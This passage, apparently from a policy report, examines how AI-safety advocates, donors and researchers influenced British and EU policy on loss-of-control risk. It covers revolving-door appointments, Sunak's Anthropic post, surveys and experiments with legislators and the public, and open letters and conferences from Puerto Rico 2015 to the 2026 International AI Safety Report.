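A training programme can place people in jobs where they will advise officials for years. Counting the former Talos fellows who work in EU institutions could overstate the programme's effect, because many of them wanted such jobs before they applied to Talos and might have found them anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants whom Talos narrowly rejected would give a fairer estimate.

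Appointments such as Jade Leung's at AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's on the AI Office's Scientific Panel gave safety researchers a channel into government. But a public body that needs to evaluate advanced models has few other places to recruit from, so it would probably hire safety researchers even if no one had tried to place them there.

Spotlight on Corruption found that 38 ministers, senior officials and special advisers took jobs at companies in the AI sector between July 2024 and September 2026, according to UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres*. Nine came from DSIT, including former officials responsible for AI policy. The total does not show how many lobby their old colleagues, or whether the prospect of such a job affected anyone's decisions in office.

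Former politicians have also taken roles at AI companies. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI, and Rishi Sunak took advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft (Bicer, 2026, *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*). Alex Sobel told the Scottish newspaper *The National* that he feared companies were hiring such people to weaken regulation. Two weeks after Bicer's article appeared, Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence.

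### Sunak's post at Anthropic

Sunak had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for advice before taking the Anthropic job. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) considered whether the post might be a reward for decisions he had made in office, and whether he could give the company privileged information or unfair access to government.

Sunak said he had never met Anthropic one-to-one as prime minister, and the Cabinet Office agreed. He had met Dario Amodei with other company heads on 24 May 2023, and might have come across the company at large events such as the Bletchley summit. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to Anthropic. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job with Anthropic as a reward, but noted that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting such a company.

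The committee was more cautious about access. Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, so much of what he knew was out of date, but governments were still deciding how to regulate AI and Anthropic had a large interest in the result. The committee therefore advised that he should not lobby the British government for the company, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf or advise on government contracts. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics where that did not conflict with his time as prime minister. Sunak said the work would be internal and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

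These restrictions ran for two years from the day he left ministerial office in July 2024, so they expired in July 2026, about ten months after the advice. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying also applies to him as long as he is an MP.

The letter makes a private understanding between Sunak and Anthropic in 2023 less likely, although it relies largely on what he and the Cabinet Office told ACOBA. It does not settle whether the company affected his views, because ACOBA was looking for conflicts of interest. Amodei could have influenced Sunak at the round table, or through advisers who passed on his arguments, without creating such a conflict.

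### Do a few donors decide which risks governments see?

Critics call this capture, which can happen even when everyone involved is sincere and nobody takes a bribe. A donor who fears loss of control pays for think tanks whose staff fear it too, university posts that train more such people, and fellowships that help them into government. When ministers then look for experts on advanced AI, they find mostly people from this network, because nobody has spent comparable sums on experts who doubt the danger. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* makes this argument about think tanks that take money from Big Tech. Each think tank may believe its own analysis, but the companies fund it because that analysis generally suits them. The same reasoning seems to apply to philanthropists.

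Some of the donors also have ties to the companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The companies control access to the models that governments want to test and supply many of the figures in official warnings. They may also benefit from the rules that safety groups propose. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a hostile profile, cites critics who say that FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would make it harder for start-ups to compete with the largest firms.

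The Code of Practice is the critics' best example, because every draft required companies to assess the risk of losing control of AI, while the drafters made assessing discrimination optional after Google and Microsoft asked them to. The text of the AI Act does not fully explain this choice, since the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to it.

Safety groups answer, correctly, that industry outspends them and that they often oppose it. NEWS.am, relaying a Politico article, reported that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments with FLI over the AI Act. FLI's Risto Uuk accused the Commission of disproportionately benefiting Big Tech. ControlAI wants to prohibit what the leading companies say they are trying to build. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites an estimate that about 500 people work on AI safety governance in some 45 organisations, far fewer than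 the technology industry's lobbyists in Brussels alone.

But being outspent does not fully answer the objection, because companies spend most of their lobbying money opposing rules and little explaining to officials why loss of control is unlikely. A small group can have a lot of influence over a subject that nobody else covers. The head of CeSIA writes that, to his knowledge, his organisation was the first to give a private presentation on loss of control at three major international institutions. He means this to show that the field is too small, but it also suggests that officials there may have heard only one account of the risk.

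The records show that industry has more money and more meetings, that several safety groups share donors, and that people move between all sides. It is much harder to establish whether the money changed anyone's views, since a donor may choose groups that already agree with it. CLTR published its case on extreme risks in 2021, so the grant of August 2024 cannot explain why it held those views, although earlier donations might. For government, the best test would be whether officials raised loss of control themselves or heard about it only from the groups and companies they met. The minutes that Commission officials must publish under new rules may eventually make this test possible in Brussels, but British ministers still publish only a short description of each meeting.

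## Surveys and experiments with legislators and the public

Researchers have polled politicians about AI, and have sent people randomly assigned messages about it and compared their reactions. These methods study beliefs more directly than registers of ministers' meetings, which show who met a minister but not what the minister believed afterwards. Little of this research deals with loss of control, and most of the experiments took place in the United States.

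### What MPs have told pollsters

The main poll of MPs on AI dates from May 2023, the month Rishi Sunak met the heads of the leading AI companies. YouGov surveyed 108 MPs online for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy (*MP survey 2023*, 2023). Forty-four per cent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Only 6 per cent thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*), a job the government's white paper had given those regulators two months earlier.

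Appraise lists jobs, fairness, the speed of development and uses such as online safety among the poll's subjects, but not extinction or loss of control, so the answers are weak evidence of MPs' views on either risk. An MP pessimistic about AI may have been thinking of unemployment, and an optimistic one may still have worried about superintelligence.

The sample of 108 MPs is also small. If it had been drawn at random from all 650, the margin of error on the 44 per cent would be about 9 percentage points. Carter reports that 7 per cent of Conservatives and 6 per cent of Labour members trusted the regulators' expertise, which is probably about four and two people respectively.

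No later poll of MPs on AI appears to have been published, and many of the members YouGov questioned left Parliament at the 2024 election, so polling can't show whether the briefings and letters of the two years after YouGov's poll changed opinion in the Commons.

Polls of the public are a poor substitute for surveys of legislators. Pearson and Jeffery's *What Do British Politicians Think?* compared the answers of 103 MPs in late 2024 with public polls that asked nearly identical questions. Half of the MPs strongly supported government borrowing to fund infrastructure, compared with about 10 per cent of the public. MPs were also far less likely than the public to think that criminal sentences were too lenient. Their views on superintelligence could differ from their constituents' by as much.

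### Emails to American state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI policy. In late 2021, with a leading AI think tank, they emailed the offices of more than 7,300 American state legislators. They chose at random which of three kinds of content each office received:

- a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition
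- expert information, with a fact sheet
- background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control

Each email also stressed either technological competition or ethics, so there were six versions. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, registered for a webinar for legislators, or attended it.

Expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control, and stories increased it by 34 per cent. The two were about equally effective, as were the two frames. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and among legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

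These are relative increases, so if 5 per cent of control offices had clicked on something, for example, a 34 per cent increase would raise that to 6.7 per cent. The control email had less to click on, so part of the difference may reflect the appeal of a story or fact sheet over an organisation's home page. A click takes very little attention and may have come from an assistant. The experiment did not measure votes, speeches or beliefs.

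MPs work full-time and have paid staff, like members of the better-resourced state legislatures, so they might open such emails at least as often. But AI was new to most legislators in 2021, whereas MPs in 2026 had heard a lot about it. The stories were also about a wrongful arrest and rivalry with China, which are easier to believe than human extinction. The results apply even less well to Brussels, where an advocate often needs to persuade one rapporteur over several months.

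Schiff and Schiff followed the experiment with a survey. They invited 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices took part, about 2 per cent, which shows how hard it is to learn what legislators think. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined the answers with case studies of state laws and found broad support for early AI policy in both parties. That support narrowed as AI became linked to subjects the parties already disagreed on, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. Belfield had expected something similar to happen to the AI community's influence. In Britain, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, examined how political orientation shapes public attitudes to AI, but ControlAI's supporters still come from across the parties.

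*Which information do politicians pay attention to* describes the closest European experiment, though it was not about AI. Researchers emailed more than 6,000 Danish election candidates, offering each a tailored report. They varied at random whether the email highlighted statistics on a problem, public concern about it, news stories or the attention that rival parties gave it. Candidates opened the report most often when the email highlighted statistics (26.9 per cent) or public concern (26.5 per cent). Advocates of AI safety can commission opinion polls, but they have no statistics on past catastrophes and have to rely on indirect measures such as AISI's figures on how fast AI's capabilities are growing.

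### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics of the extinction argument often say it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. They argued that seriously discussing actual risks and acting to contain them would do more good than frightening people. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than biased software they have already sold. Others see an injustice between countries. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, wealthy people in the global North choose the danger that worries them, while people elsewhere already suffer from disinformation.

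The same paper reports that a House of Lords committee took a milder view. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the objection in three experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

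Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risk. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

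The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
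| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, and in the first experiment they increased concern about immediate harm too. Only the second experiment's −0.42 result suggests that they distracted people from immediate harms, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Its figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same rating, so a large drop is unlikely. All four groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

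There is less evidence for Britain than the total of 10,800 suggests, because only the experiment that found the possible drop included British participants, and its published estimate combines them with Americans. Participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. And they gave ratings, so they could become more worried about one danger without caring less about another.

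### Ministers' time and public money

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because although a voter can worry about both extinction and biased software, a minister who spends an hour on one has an hour less for the other. The same applies to a two-day summit or a fixed research budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the better conclusion that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

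The evidence is mixed on whether attention to catastrophic risk has displaced work on bias and discrimination in British and European institutions. The Bletchley summit devoted considerable time to catastrophic risk, but it might not have been held without that subject. The taskforce's first £100 million would probably otherwise have gone to British industry, not to research on bias. AISI dropped bias in 2025, but concern about crime and cyber attacks may have influenced that decision more than concern about extinction. The EU's Code of Practice looks more like what critics describe, although the companies that lobbied against a duty to assess discrimination may have done so regardless of concern about loss of control.

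*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction objection as a formal argument and questions its causal claims. For example, critics blame talk of existential risk for hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made more people worry about existential risk. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible if advocates discuss only abstract future systems and play down current harms, or if company heads use talk of existential risk to resist regulation.

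*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about existential risk has not drawn resources from present harms. A fair test would track staff, grants and parliamentary time for both subjects from before 2023. It would also estimate what present harms would have received without the concern about existential risk, since resources for both could have grown even if that concern slowed the growth for present harms.

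### Which messages raise concern

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to increase public awareness of existential risk, has studied how well the media do this. *Paper summary* introduces a study by the group's researcher Alexia Georgiadis, who examined how messages about the risk affect American and Dutch readers. *AI x-risk in the news* describes another study, in which participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 before and after they read an article or watched a video. The researchers also examined whether the length of the article or video and people's trust in the source made a difference, and asked about a moratorium on AI development.

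A before-and-after comparison is weaker than the design Hoes and Gilardi used. Participants who answer a question about extinction, read an article about it and then answer the question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. A control group that read about something else would help show how much of any change came from repeating the question. A reader of *Paper summary* also warned that people on Prolific tend to be liberal and well educated. Hoes and Gilardi partly dealt with this by balancing their samples for ideology and gender.

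Fear may make people take the risk seriously without making them support a particular remedy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for making people see a risk, but explaining that regulation could work seemed even more important for winning support for it. Campaigners who describe extinction at length but mention the proposed law only briefly may therefore be using their time badly.

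Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages might fail to mobilise people because many prefer not to think about death, most underestimate exponential growth, and few can relate the end of humanity to their own lives. This is compatible with the experiments above, since a headline can raise a rating by a quarter of a point without persuading anyone to join a campaign.

### How the question changes the answer

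British polls from 2025 and 2026 found considerable unease about AI. MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (September 2025) reported that 39 per cent of people in a poll for the Tony Blair Institute saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. Fifty-nine per cent saw it as a risk to national security. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, concluded that the public was worried and wanted AI controlled.

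King's College London's *AI and the future of work* surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. The university's summary, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, reports that 41 per cent were afraid of AI and 24 per cent thought it positive for humanity. Two thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed development and innovation. This last result is more informative than most because the question included a trade-off.

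None of these figures measures opinion on superintelligence. People may want regulation because of fake images or a threat to their jobs, so a campaigner who cites the two-thirds figure as support for a ban overstates the evidence.

The Existential Risk Observatory has used an open question since December 2022 to measure how many people think of AI as an extinction risk without prompting. The Observatory asks respondents to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. A question that named AI would normally give a higher figure, because it would remind people of a danger they might not have thought of. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) recorded a sudden 10-point rise in the share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, though people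 can hold that view without thinking extinction is likely.

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought existential harms much less likely than immediate ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. A pollster who asks only how serious extinction would be can therefore make the public look as worried about it as about misinformation, but will find much less concern by asking how likely it is.

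The introduction to a survey question can have a similar effect. Public First's *AI safety*, which presents research on public opinion, tells readers that superintelligent systems would by default be extremely dangerous. A question that began with that statement would probably produce more support for a ban than one that also gave the sceptics' reasons. The Danish experiment suggests that politicians pay attention to public opinion, so groups on every side have a reason to choose wording that helps them.

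### A trial of briefings

No published experiment appears to have offered briefings on loss of control to randomly chosen legislators and not to others. ControlAI's signing rates don't measure the effect of briefings, because there is no comparison group.

Adam Zelizer has shown that such a trial is practical. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 members of a state legislature in the American South on behalf of one of its caucuses. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each member, so he could compare the positions of members who had been briefed on a bill with those of members who had not.

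An independent researcher could offer AI briefings to randomly chosen legislators, then follow all legislators, including those not offered one, for six months. The main outcome might be whether a member raised loss of control over AI in a speech, written question or amendment. Whoever classified the speeches should not know which members had received the offer. Votes would be less useful, because parties tell MPs how to vote most of the time.

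The sample size needed depends heavily on how many legislators accept the offer of a briefing. Suppose that 5 per cent would raise the subject without a briefing and 15 per cent with one. The researcher must compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, since those who accept are probably more interested to begin with. This dilutes the measured effect, because the first group includes legislators who declined. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

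| Share of offers accepted | Rate of raising the subject in the offered group | Total legislators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | About 2,100 |
| 50% | 10% | About 860 |
| 100% | 15% | About 280 |

The design in the first row requires more people than the roughly 1,750 members of all the British legislatures. A smaller trial would recruit legislators who have already agreed to a meeting and decide at random who has it now and who waits six months. If nobody dropped out, about 280 legislators would be enough, with 140 briefed at the start. That is feasible for a small organisation. ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* describes the same number of briefings, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that about three employees worked directly on British parliamentary advocacy. The result would apply only to legislators willing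 to meet, but those are the people a campaign can brief.

The researcher could measure signatures as a second outcome by emailing ControlAI's statement to both groups and seeing how many more signatures came from the group offered an immediate briefing. This could work because some politicians have signed the statement by email without a meeting.

Conversation between members is harder to deal with. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) studied how legislators take cues from one another as well as from briefings. If briefed members persuaded colleagues who were still waiting, the two groups would become more alike and the trial would underestimate the effect of the briefings. ControlAI hopes for this kind of spread. The researcher could assign whole groups of close colleagues together, but would then need a larger sample. With groups of ten whose members' behaviour was slightly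 correlated (a coefficient of 0.05), the sample would have to be 45 per cent larger, rising from 280 to about 400.

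## Research leaders: conferences, open letters and joint reports

Computer-science research leaders, unlike many MPs, already know how developers train AI systems. Advocates have therefore mostly tried to get respected researchers to discuss the risk with one another, first at private conferences and later through public letters and joint reports.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less than a year old when it held a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and all three founders of DeepMind. CSER and Jaan Tallinn helped to fund and organise the event.

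The programme covered jobs, the law on self-driving cars and when machines might match human abilities, as well as superintelligence. In the session on superintelligence, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk appeared alongside Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. On two afternoons the organisers left more than two hours free for conversation on the beach.

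FLI barred journalists and did not let participants share anyone's remarks without permission, because it wanted a candid discussion. This probably helped both sides, since laboratory heads could admit to some worry, and sceptics could concede a point, without prompting sensational headlines. Inviting sceptics also made sense, because an agreement limited to people who already feared superintelligence would have persuaded few others.

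The conference led to an open letter, which over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) contains the text, which recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter was easy to sign because few engineers would disagree with that aim and the text doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction.

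More than 11,000 people eventually signed the letter. They included Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford and chair of Europe's coordinating committee for AI; Christopher Bishop of Microsoft Research; Andrew Davison, who ran a robotics laboratory at Imperial; and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later one of the best-known sceptics of extinction risk from AI. The text was mild, but within a day some journalists had called it "apocalyptic", as FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015), complained in *Let's Get Prepared!*.

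FLI then invited researchers to apply for grants. It received almost 300 proposals and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, *And the winners are…*, 2015). Most of the money came from Musk. FHI and CSER received a £1 million grant (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Many of the projects had only about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes as less than the expected cost of one graduate student. Grants of that size could start a project but were unlikely to change a laboratory's direction.

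Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars*, published on FLI's website at the end of the year, that few AI researchers had been worried about safety in January 2015, "but that all changed quickly". This is FLI's account of its own success, and it leaves out earlier interest. The letter cites a panel on long-term AI that AAAI, the main American AI society, set up in 2008. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, both helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, so some of the leaders there did not need persuading.

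There is better evidence that the letter affected a public funder. Open Philanthropy understood that an official at the US National Science Foundation had contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell then argued for language similar to the letter's in a call for research proposals. Open Philanthropy, which had contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's grants, concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on such calls than it had expected.

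### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held its next large conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed limits on genetic engineering in 1975. All three founders of CSER spoke or sat on panels, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and researchers from FHI and LCFI also attended.

Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) is a candid first-hand account by a blogger. One popular talk was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his work on the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. The blogger thought the varied programme made attendance easier to justify, because people could tell colleagues that they had come to hear about unemployment or autonomous weapons. At the conference, public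 sceptics of superintelligence saw eminent researchers applaud calls to study it.

ControlAI later tried to create the same kind of common knowledge among MPs. But people can believe in an agreement that does not exist. The blogger wrote that the conference made everyone seem to agree "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

The conference also produced 23 principles, through a process that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). FLI drew up a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying the participants, and had small groups debate it at the conference. It then asked everyone about each version of each principle and kept those that at least 90 per cent supported. A threshold that high favours vague wording, and the blogger called most of the principles "generic platitudes", although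 he also heard of tables where people nearly came to blows over them.

Even people who signed the principles could disagree about priorities. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, said he agreed with it as a scientist, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman AI. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

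### Dialogues with Chinese scientists

Asilomar participants were mostly American and European, and Slate Star Codex reported that they realised they lacked similar contacts in China and Russia. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, partly filled this gap. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the dialogues to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons.

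Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the Ditchley meeting with the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The participants' statement goes much further than the Asilomar principles. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they warned that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, independent audits, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

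Nineteen people signed the statement, including Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, and two researchers from GovAI. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed. The statement came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, too late to affect the wording governments had negotiated, though the participants could have influenced officials privately earlier that month.

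Scientists meeting in Venice in September 2024 worked out the proposals in more detail. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) proposes emergency agreements between national safety authorities, research on how countries could verify one another's claims, and a duty on developers to show with high confidence that their most capable models are safe before release. The scientists drafted the text in the first half of the event and presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, in the second. Zhang said afterwards that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in forming policy. He was a convenor and named no particular policy, so his remark needs checking before it can count as evidence of influence.

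### Three public statements

By 2023, FLI had become more confrontational towards the laboratories. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI co-founder who attended the Puerto Rico conference and helped draft the pause letter, recalled a collegial mood in 2015. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*. Private goodwill between laboratory heads has less influence when each expects the others to press ahead.

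The pause letter of March 2023 quoted an Asilomar principle that called for careful planning for advanced AI, and said that nobody was planning with such care. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it. Signatories from Britain included Emad Mostaque, who ran the London company Stability AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

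Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement on extinction risk from AI, which ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Martin Rees and Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner in Grenoble.

The third text, from October 2025, also came from FLI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, along with non-scientists such as Prince Harry and Richard Branson.

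| Text | Length | Demand | Signatures | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | Pause of at least six months | Over 30,000 | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | No specific action | More than 350 at launch | All three |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | Ban, with two conditions for lifting it | Over 134,000 | None |

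The signature totals are a poor guide to how many research leaders signed, because FLI invited the general public to sign its letters and the Center for AI Safety sought out other prominent people as well as scientists.

The extinction statement, the shortest text, attracted the most senior signatories mainly because signing it committed them to no particular action. Its brevity also helped, because a reader who shared the general worry could object to many details in the 600-word letter. But the superintelligence statement is only eight words longer than the extinction statement, and the three company heads did not sign it. Signing would have meant calling for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

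In another 2025 text, more than 200 people asked governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that senior employees of all three companies signed, but not their chief executives. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, sees the demand for binding rules as the crucial difference from the earlier letters. Commercial rivalry and American politics had also changed since May 2023, so that demand may not fully explain why the chief executives didn't sign.

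European politicians responded to both 2023 texts, in the twelve MEPs' letter and von der Leyen's speech. By October 2026, after that summer's incidents, about 400 scientists from 34 countries had called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyber attacks and to keep a register of serious incidents (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026)). LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk.

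### Organised dissent

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is Britain's professional body for computing. On 7 June 2023, the day Sunak announced the AI summit, it began collecting signatures for a letter to counter what it called "AI doom". BCS reports that more than 1,370 people signed. The signatories denied that AI is an existential threat and predicted that it will be a "transformative force for good" if people make the right decisions about it. They asked for professional standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation.

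The letter's signatories included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and two emeritus professors with long careers in AI, Austin Tate of Edinburgh and Max Bramer of Portsmouth. Others came from industry, health care and professional bodies. The letter is good evidence that many British computing professionals rejected the talk of extinction. It is weaker evidence about the views of people who run large machine-learning groups, because few of the signatories BCS named were in that position.

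A group of BCS fellows also argued against a pause in a paper, warning that some countries and companies would ignore it and that bad actors would gain an advantage. BCS wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a position similar to the one France, Germany and Italy took later that year. These are serious objections to the pause letter, but they would apply just as well if the risk of extinction were real.

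BCS gave less support for the claim that there is no existential threat. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said that AI would not grow up like the Terminator, but the usual argument for loss of control does not depend on malicious robots. The extinction statement gives no argument for its claim either, so readers had to judge the two texts mostly by who had signed them. BCS also had an interest in the outcome, because it awards professional qualifications in computing and wanted licensed professionals to build AI.

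Britain's national academies took a position between the two letters. After the Bletchley summit, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences said it was crucial to address both AI's immediate effects and longer-term concerns about existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*). They did not say how likely a catastrophe was or which concern should come first.

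The two main research networks on the continent have mainly asked for more European AI research, whereas the pause letter asked for a halt to some of it. Machine-learning researchers started ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, in 2018 because they feared that Europe was losing its best people to American companies and universities. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that began the same year, has campaigned for "human-centred" AI and for a large shared research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

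Their aims do not commit members to a view on extinction, and some of their work is relevant to safety. ELLIS researchers helped set up ELSA, an EU-funded network on secure and safe AI, which studies resistance to attack, privacy and human oversight. Researchers can work on these topics without believing that superintelligence is near. A pause in frontier AI development might have helped European laboratories catch up, but they had reason to fear that rules written for OpenAI would later apply to them.

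### A paper in *Science*

In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by 25 authors including Bengio, Hinton, Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Two younger researchers, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, coordinated the work, partly from Oxford. Frank Hutter, who heads the ELLIS unit in Freiburg, also co-wrote it, so ELLIS's focus on European research did not stop its members from joining such efforts.

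The paper appeared in the journal's policy section and reports no new experiments. It argues that companies are racing to build systems that act on their own while safety research lags behind, and estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. It calls on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. It also argues that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if necessary.

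Co-authoring a paper is a stronger commitment than signing one sentence, because a co-author endorses details like these. But co-authorship does not make the proposals independent of earlier ones. The participants at Ditchley had also asked for a third of research budgets, and at least six of them, including Bengio, Yao and Russell, co-wrote the paper.

The paper was timed for policymakers. A first version came out the week before the Bletchley summit, and the final version came out the day before the next summit, in Seoul.

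### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley commissioned a regular summary of the science, and Sunak's government chose Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second, published in February 2026, is 220 pages long.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to the report, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. The acknowledgements list civil society reviewers, including GovAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is better known for work on AI's present effects.

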